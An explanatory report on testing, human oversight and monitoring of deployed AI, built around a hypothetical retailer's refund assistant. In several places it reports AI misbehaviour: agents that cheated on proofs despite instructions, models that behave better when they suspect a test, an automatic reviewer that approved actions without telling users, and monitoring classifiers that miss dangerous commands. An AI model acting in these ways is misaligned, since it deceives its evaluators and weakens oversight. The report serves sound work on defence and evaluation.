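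Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating would start in a real company. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that began cheating on their own. They were proving mathematical theorems and found one another's fraudulent proofs in a shared library. A retailer could create similar conditions by letting its assistant consult past refunds as examples. If staff approve one refund that breaks the rules, later copies of the assistant may treat it as a precedent. Nobody has tested this with refunds, but the retailer could by planting a bad refund in a test version of the record.

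### Models that suspect a test

A laboratory result predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both places. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *q* of cases, and misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

With invented numbers, let *a* be 0 and *b* be 5%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of laboratory cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real cases, the rate in use will be 4.5%, more than 20 times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

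The 96% in the example comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In it, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The other numbers in the example are unknown. A model may suspect a test without changing its behavior, and it may also suspect one during real work.

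*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, argues that claims about test awareness should state their conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. A deployer could usefully compare how often the model voices suspicion of being tested in laboratory runs and in ordinary traffic, and check whether it behaves differently when it does. The retailer can make its own tests harder to recognise by using real e-mails with a few details changed, since stock attack phrases are easier for a model to spot.

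### Testing the finished application

Most of these experiments use invented tasks. The fine-tuning studies test models with requests for help with crimes that a shop's customers rarely mention, and the tools in the agent studies don't move real money. Deng and colleagues followed real users, but in a research app and without a comparison group. The experiments show that a change can affect safety, but the retailer can't use them to determine its own failure rate.

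Testing the whole application, as Singapore's Government Technology Agency does, addresses part of this problem. Under the agency's framework, an organisation first consults its legal, product and technical staff to decide which harms matter to it. A maker of aircraft parts may worry most about wrong technical answers, while the maker of a companion app may tolerate those but not hateful content. The testers then write prompts for each risk in the language and context of the application's users. They leave out tests that make no sense for the application, such as checking whether a biology tutor refuses to discuss medicine.

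Goh and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies of their two chatbots because it recognised different styles of refusal best, and they recommend checking any such judge against human ratings. Through the tests, the teams found problems early enough to address them before release. The framework sets no pass mark, so an organisation uses its first result as a baseline, reads the failures and decides which ones it can accept. The tests cover only simple or common attacks that an ordinary or reasonably knowledgeable user might try, so a determined fraudster could still succeed.

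Goh and colleagues don't report what the testing cost. Their two sets contain 35,200 prompts in total. At an invented price of one cent per reply, including its automatic rating, a full run would cost $352, which most shops could afford. People's time is the larger expense. Spending one minute on each of 2% of the replies would take almost 12 hours, not counting the time needed to write prompts or fix faults. Singapore's agency is building a shared testing platform for its teams, but a small shop has no such agency to help it. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may shift work from model developers to the companies that use the models.

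A small deployer can start with far fewer prompts if it looks for large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

prompts before the change and as many after it. For a rise like the one in Tiny Aya's Korean answers, from 5.2% to 17.9%, that is about 95. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it is about 2,300. The retailer could write 95 prompts in each language its customers use within a few days, and run them again whenever it retrains the model, edits the instructions or adds a tool.

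## Studies of what trained users can and cannot catch

A retailer that reruns its tests after every change will still miss some wrong refunds, and it relies on the staff who review its approval queue to catch them. Many organisations that use AI also assume that a trained person will notice an error and step in. To do so, that person must see evidence of the error, have time to examine it, be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and have the authority to stop the action.

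A weakness in any of these four conditions reduces the benefit of the others. If each one held in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones hold (an invented figure), staff would stop about 66% (0.9⁴) of the wrong refunds. Meeting the retailer's target of 90% would require each condition to hold in about 97% of such cases.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the model's real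 recommendations, while the rest saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points.

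The course did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. But every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they did better than untrained physicians would have. The trial also had no group working without AI.

Professional experience helps users catch AI errors, but often not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

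| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experts in other fields show a similar weakness, though how much their expertise protects them varies. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions, tutors got 66% of the questions wrong when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that further training helped much more, but it included only 20 radiology residents. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), wrong guidance led examiners to change their decisions for the worse in 16.4% of cases, with no significant difference between experts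 and others.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Larger experiments have used a task that a beginner can learn in a few minutes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

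The probability that people changed their answer after advice from the AI was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If so, a short course could leave a complete beginner more dependent on AI than before. But they compared people who already differed in background and didn't teach anyone about AI. Their measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

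Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't do a task alone has little basis for rejecting advice about it, even if they know a lot about AI.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets weren't simply more inclined to reject advice, since both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials.

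West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in combat, which may explain the difference. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before they did. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

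A more reliable model can also make its supervisors less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's first model gets 10% of refunds wrong and its staff catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of refunds are wrong and go uncaught. A better model gets 2% wrong, but the staff now catch only 20% of the errors, so 1.6% go uncaught. The retailer is better off with the second model, but if it assumes that its staff still catch 60% of errors, it will expect only 0.8% to go uncaught, half the real figure.

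### Courses, explanations and forced second looks

Training can raise people's scores on a questionnaire without improving the skill that matters. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about AI by playing the part of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. On the item about recognising AI persuasion, they scored 5.53 and the control group scored 5.42, a difference that could be due to chance. A company could probably count such a course towards the EU's AI literacy duty.

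Explanations of the AI's advice can mislead people too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Written explanations misled people without AI experience most often, leading them to switch to the AI's wrong answer 73.3% of the time. For people with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading, at 59.0%.

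More informative displays may change how readily people accept advice without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the researchers varied how they presented advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They compare the two displays below most closely.

| Display | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43.8% | 32.2% | 11.6 points |
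| Richer | 35.4% | 22.6% | 12.8 points |

People with the richer display rejected less advice, both right and wrong, but the difference in the last column, a rough measure of how well people tell the two apart, barely changed. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have done better by accepting all of it.

Staff could meet the retailer's target by rejecting every refund, so the retailer also has to measure how many good refunds they turn down.

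There is less evidence for warnings and confidence ratings than their popularity suggests. In the nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn described some AI systems as extensively tested and others as "still undergoing testing". People were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer when the system was described as extensively tested. The difference was larger among the cadets, who changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. This suggests that some trained users can use test results if someone passes them on.

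*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy* and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) both suggest displaying how confident the AI is, but neither tested whether this helps. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI's help, but their own confidence didn't track whether the AI was right.

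A "cognitive forcing function" makes people think before they see the AI's answer, for example by hiding the recommendation until they have recorded a judgement. Such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, according to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises. But three of them failed in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. The aircraft experiments also made everyone answer before they saw any advice, and some people still switched to a wrong answer.

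It is unclear how long any of these benefits last. Someone reviewing an approval queue has to stay alert for months, but Qazi and colleagues tested the physicians in a single 75-minute session, and the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes.

### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use coding agents have a task similar to that of the retailer's staff. Claude Code can require its user's approval before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

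To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each worked on a coding task, and at some point the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe) reviews actions instead of the user. The published figures give the full breakdown:

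| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder for people to catch. A company that put a person behind the classifier and multiplied the two failure rates would expect to miss 9.5% of such commands overall, but the actual figure was 10.4%. The difference is small here mainly because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

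The testers also got worse during a session. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't fall.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because users get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Even so, ownership would have to make a very large difference to turn 13.6% into a reliable check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

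People examine some requests more closely than others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command, because the user can see what the agent is trying to do.

As programmers gain experience, they tend to stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Supervising this way could be sensible,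 but it works only for mistakes the user can spot and undo in time. Through Anthropic's API, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In the same study, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often corrected it after it had finished. Users can often repair a coding mistake afterwards, but a mistaken refund is harder to recover.

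Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to follow. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways, and a model judged both expertise and success. For the retailer, this suggests choosing approvers who know the returns policy and common frauds, even if they know little about AI.

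Some products give users no chance to approve an agent's actions, and training can't make up for that. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users couldn't approve or deny its actions. Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but sometimes let an automatic reviewer approve an action without telling the user. Staufer and colleagues also found that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started.

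### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame whoever was supposed to be watching it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she analysed several well-known accidents and their news coverage, and described how responsibility can fall on a person "who had limited control" over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, a group that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

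The operator may lack any of the four conditions. Before the first 737 MAX crash, for example, Boeing had not told the pilots about the software that kept pushing the plane's nose down. The retailer's approver might see only a name and an amount, have ten seconds per refund, and have a manager who complains about delays. If a fraudulent refund gets through, the log will still record that the approver clicked "approve".

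*From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 workers in health care, finance and management. In some jobs, the AI made the decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer without ever having had a chance to approve it. Workers couldn't always understand the decision or correct it, even when the system had missed something important. The interviews present only the workers' side and can't show how common this problem is.

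Managers often hear the opposite advice, that every AI decision needs a named, accountable person. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended this in September 2026, after consulting a panel of experts. One panellist, Simon Chesterman, warned that companies and governments can escape responsibility by talking as if the AI had decided. Naming someone could also help in practice, because a person who knows they will have to explain a refund may look at it more carefully, while a check assigned to a whole department may not get done.

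The evidence on whether accountability makes people more careful is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In work at Arizona State University, Wilkins cites other experiments in which accountability did improve performance, including one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000.

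Naming someone as responsible therefore seems worthwhile where that person can make the check, but it can't give them information that isn't on the screen. The retailer could hold an approver responsible for following the refund policy, and hold the manager who sets the queue size responsible for giving approvers enough time to follow it. The same MIT Sloan article recommends governing the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys it. That is harder than writing a name on a form, so a company may do no more than name someone.

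### What to ask of training, and who checks it

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend combining training, design and organisational processes to reduce automation bias. The four conditions suggest how to divide the work among developers, deployers and trained users.

| Condition | What training can do | What design and management have to do |
|---|---|---|
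| Sees the evidence | Teach staff where to look | Show the order, the e-mail and the policy on one screen |
| Has time | Teach staff which cases need longer | Limit the queue and remove pointless requests |
| Can tell right from wrong | Teach the policy and the model's usual mistakes, with practice on planted errors | Give staff a source to check against, and ask for their judgement first in difficult cases |
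| Has authority to stop | Teach staff when to stop the system and how | Provide the button, and don't punish people for using it |

Training can help most with the third condition. For clinicians, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and a first assessment made without AI advice. This seems more promising than a lecture on automation bias because people practise what they will have to do.

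The shop itself has to find out whether the training worked, because neither the course provider nor the developer can see the approval queue, and a shop has no operational testers like the military's.

According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an organisation could measure how long approvals take, how often staff edit or reject a proposal, what they can see on the screen, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. The paper also recommends planting harmless but incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. If staff approve everything, the system is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. The retailer's assistant would then be issuing large refunds by itself, and the approval step would only add delay.

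A handful of planted refunds is too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If staff catch 27 out of 30, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. If they catch 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. At two planted refunds a day in a daily queue of 100, it would take 50 working days to plant 100. That is slow, but it spreads the test across shifts and shows whether staff become less careful over time. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the assistant makes, since staff who catch an obvious error, such as a $9,000 refund for a pair of socks, may still miss a plausible fraud.

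This needs to be somebody's job. In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (2025), Levinson, a technology entrepreneur who joined the US Space Force, compares AI to a car, which needs one check for the vehicle and another for the driver. He proposes that each small military team appoint a "quality assurance sentinel", who knows the team's subject well but needn't understand algorithms. The sentinel would keep 20 to 50 test cases for each use, rerun them whenever the model or its instructions change, and return to the old version if quality drops. This is cheap enough for a shop to do. But even if the model passes all 50 cases, its error rate could still be almost 6%. Levinson also wants the sentinel to approve every output that the team uses in its briefings and products. A person who does that all day is likely to tire as Anthropic's testers did, so the retailer should plant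 errors in the sentinel's queue too.

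## Field evidence on local validation and monitoring after release

US hospitals have used predictive software for decades, and some have tested purchased models on their own patients and published the results. The best-known case is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its mistakes are easier to count than those of an assistant that writes replies and issues refunds, because hospitals can compare its score with whether the patient later has sepsis.

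### A purchased sepsis model at one hospital

More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' record-keeping software. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

A common measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

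*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

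Most of the gap came from how sepsis and its onset were defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic counted cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for flagging patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

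Epic based its figures on an assumption about how the model would be used that the hospital didn't share, and the hospital could discover this because it had the patients' records. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

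Nurses were the first to notice another problem, which was that they were getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 because of the nurses' complaints, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff. Each nurse saw only a few patients, but the hospital could act because it collected their complaints in one place.

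### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can train further on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had done this extra training. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests at three sites gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86.

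| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time Epic's figures were about right, or even conservative. But a hospital can't work out from them where to set the alert. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would give its staff many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14.

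The results also depend on what the testers count. When each patient is counted once per stay, the model flags about eight Michigan patients for each one who develops sepsis. But the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. If staff responded to every high score, they would have to check 69 to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. On Epic's advice, the researchers also ignored scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

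After the switch, the hospitals kept the old version running silently on the same patients, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. However, clinicians saw only the new version's alerts, and an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis. This may have favoured the new version, but the effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed at its historical level.

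### How many hospitals check their models

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records. The survey asked these hospitals whether they evaluated their models:

| Check | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
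|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after release | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

Testing is common and becoming more thorough, but roughly four in ten of these hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after release. Few hospitals said they did no checks. Many more answered "don't know", even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked a model, probably no one is clearly responsible for checking it.

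About three quarters of the hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluation, such as an AI committee and the heads of departments. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where business staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model in turn. Sharing accountability works if each group has its own task. Otherwise, each may assume that another has checked the sepsis scores.

A summary by the University of Minnesota gives lower figures for 2023, with 61% of hospitals evaluating accuracy and 44% evaluating bias. These figures come from the same survey, but the researchers probably counted only hospitals that checked most of their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that had built their own tools were more likely to test locally than those that used their record vendor's. A likely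 reason is that a hospital able to build a model also employs people who can test one. But bought models need local testing more, because hospitals know less about them.

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from third-party developers and 29% had developed some themselves. The study doesn't cover evaluation, so it doesn't show whether testing kept up with adoption. Testing a written note is harder than testing a sepsis score, because someone has to compare the note with what the doctor and patient said.

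All these figures are self-reported by hospitals, and about half of those surveyed responded. A hospital can answer "yes" whether it ran a study like Michigan's or looked at a vendor's chart.

### What to monitor, and who should do it

Outside medicine there is less to count. For the US government report NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in the spring of 2025 with more than 200 people, including developers, deployers, outside evaluators and federal staff. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring, shown here with illustrative questions for the retailer:

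| Category | What the retailer might ask | Who has most of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are refund decisions still right? | Retailer |
| Operational | Does the service respond reliably and on time? | Retailer, developer and any cloud company |
| Human factors | Do staff still catch wrong refunds? | Retailer |
| Security | Are attackers using new tricks? | Developer and retailer, each in part |
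| Compliance | Do the logs and notices to customers meet the law? | Retailer |
| Large-scale impacts | Do assistants at many shops turn away the same kinds of people? | Nobody |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems work together.

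Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor. Participants repeatedly raised this question and asked how to avoid putting the burden on end users. The table suggests that the retailer is best placed to monitor most categories, because it has the data and can switch the assistant off. But it needs the developer's help with security, and no single company can see the large-scale effects.

Developers and deployers would have to exchange information for this to work, and the workshops identified several obstacles:

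- Personal data and privacy promises to business customers can make it illegal, or a breach of contract, to share logs.
- Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary.
- There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and each public database uses its own criteria.
- People don't know where to report bad model behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw.
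- Employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't see.

Laws that set deadlines for reporting serious incidents help only a little, because the reports go to governments and not to other deployers of the same model.

The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. The participants weren't a random sample, and the organisers worked from notes, not recordings. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, before many companies had much experience with agents.

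### What each party can see

Suppose a new trick for getting refunds appears in one of every 200,000 customer e-mails (the numbers in this example are invented). A retailer that gets 20,000 e-mails a month will see it about once every ten months and will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. If 10,000 similar retailers use the same model, the developer's systems process 1,000 of these e-mails a month, which is enough to reveal a pattern. But the developer can't tell which of them led to an improper payment. The retailers find that out later, when parcels turn up or the accounts don't balance.

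| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Patterns across many customers; the model's internals | Whether a refund was right; what staff did with a proposal |
| Deployer | Its own logs, complaints and losses; staff decisions | The model's internals; other customers' incidents |
| Trained user | One case, sometimes with background that no log contains | Error rates; cases that skip the approval queue |

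Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index on the developer's side. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer finds out, through monitoring or from customers, and passes the information on. Analysing conversations in bulk helps only partly. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in how people use Claude, but its designers acknowledge that it can't show what a user intended or the full effects on society. Even complete logs may now be less informative, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

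### Contracts that limit what the developer keeps

A developer can look for patterns across requests only if there is a record of them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Customers with sensitive data often want a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor replies after answering a request. Automatic filters still check each request, and Anthropic keeps their results even under such an agreement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

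Some attacks pass filters that look at one request at a time. A fraudster can spread a scheme over 50 harmless-looking messages, or try slight variations until one works. For this reason, Anthropic requires data to be kept for at least 30 days for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models as of November.

OpenAI proposed a different solution in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate it. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios,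 2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. Two weeks later, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from its requirement after complaints from business customers.

Under Anthropic's terms of late November, the 30-day rule is still the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications. That probably excludes an assistant that writes to the public. Anthropic is also phasing in a permanent option that allows the monitoring data to stay in cloud storage the customer controls.

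Both companies are moving part of the work to the deployer. A bank with a security department can investigate an alert better than the developer because it knows its own customers, but a retailer might get an alert that nobody reads. Whichever terms the retailer chooses, it has to keep its own logs. If it discovers a fraud when it closes its accounts after three months, the developer will normally have deleted the conversation two months earlier.

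Buying the model through a cloud company changes who holds the data. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has two services for this, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic processes the data on Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon processes it on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic writes that the 30 days of data retained on Bedrock stay in Amazon's environment, but AWS requires customers who want Fable 5 to switch on a setting called "provider data share". A retailer should ask both companies who can read the retained data and which of them would call if the data showed an attack.

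When the retailer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing and the retailer has to build all the monitoring. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) show in *SAFESHIELD* that installing several filters isn't enough. Their system checks each request, chooses how to handle it, looks for supporting documents, and decides whether to release the reply. When they stopped passing the documents to the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, even though every filter still worked. The system also records each decision, including decisions to let something through. The retailer could easily keep similar records, and would need them to calculate any failure rate.

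### When the model changes

A retailer's software has to name a model in each request it sends. It can use a general name, which the developer may redirect to a newer version, or the name of one fixed version. Choosing a fixed version is called version pinning. Without pinning, the assistant's behaviour can change suddenly under the same model name, as ChatGPT's did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

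A deployer can pin a model version only until the developer retires it, and Anthropic promises just 60 days' notice. Pinning also doesn't necessarily prevent changes to what surrounds the model, such as the filters that block requests or the older model that answers in its place, and those changes may not be announced.

Two months is enough for an orderly change if the retailer has prepared for it:

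1. Before any notice arrives, it pins a version and collects a few hundred past cases with known right answers.
2. When the developer announces a retirement date, the retailer runs the new version on those cases, and a person reviews every decision that differs.
3. For a few weeks, it runs the new version silently on live e-mails, with the refund tool disconnected, while the old one does the work.
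4. It adjusts its instructions and thresholds, and shows the approval staff what kinds of mistakes the new version makes.
5. It switches over while the old version is still available, so that it can go back.

A retailer that rents the model from a cloud company should check that company's retirement dates too, because they may differ from the developer's.

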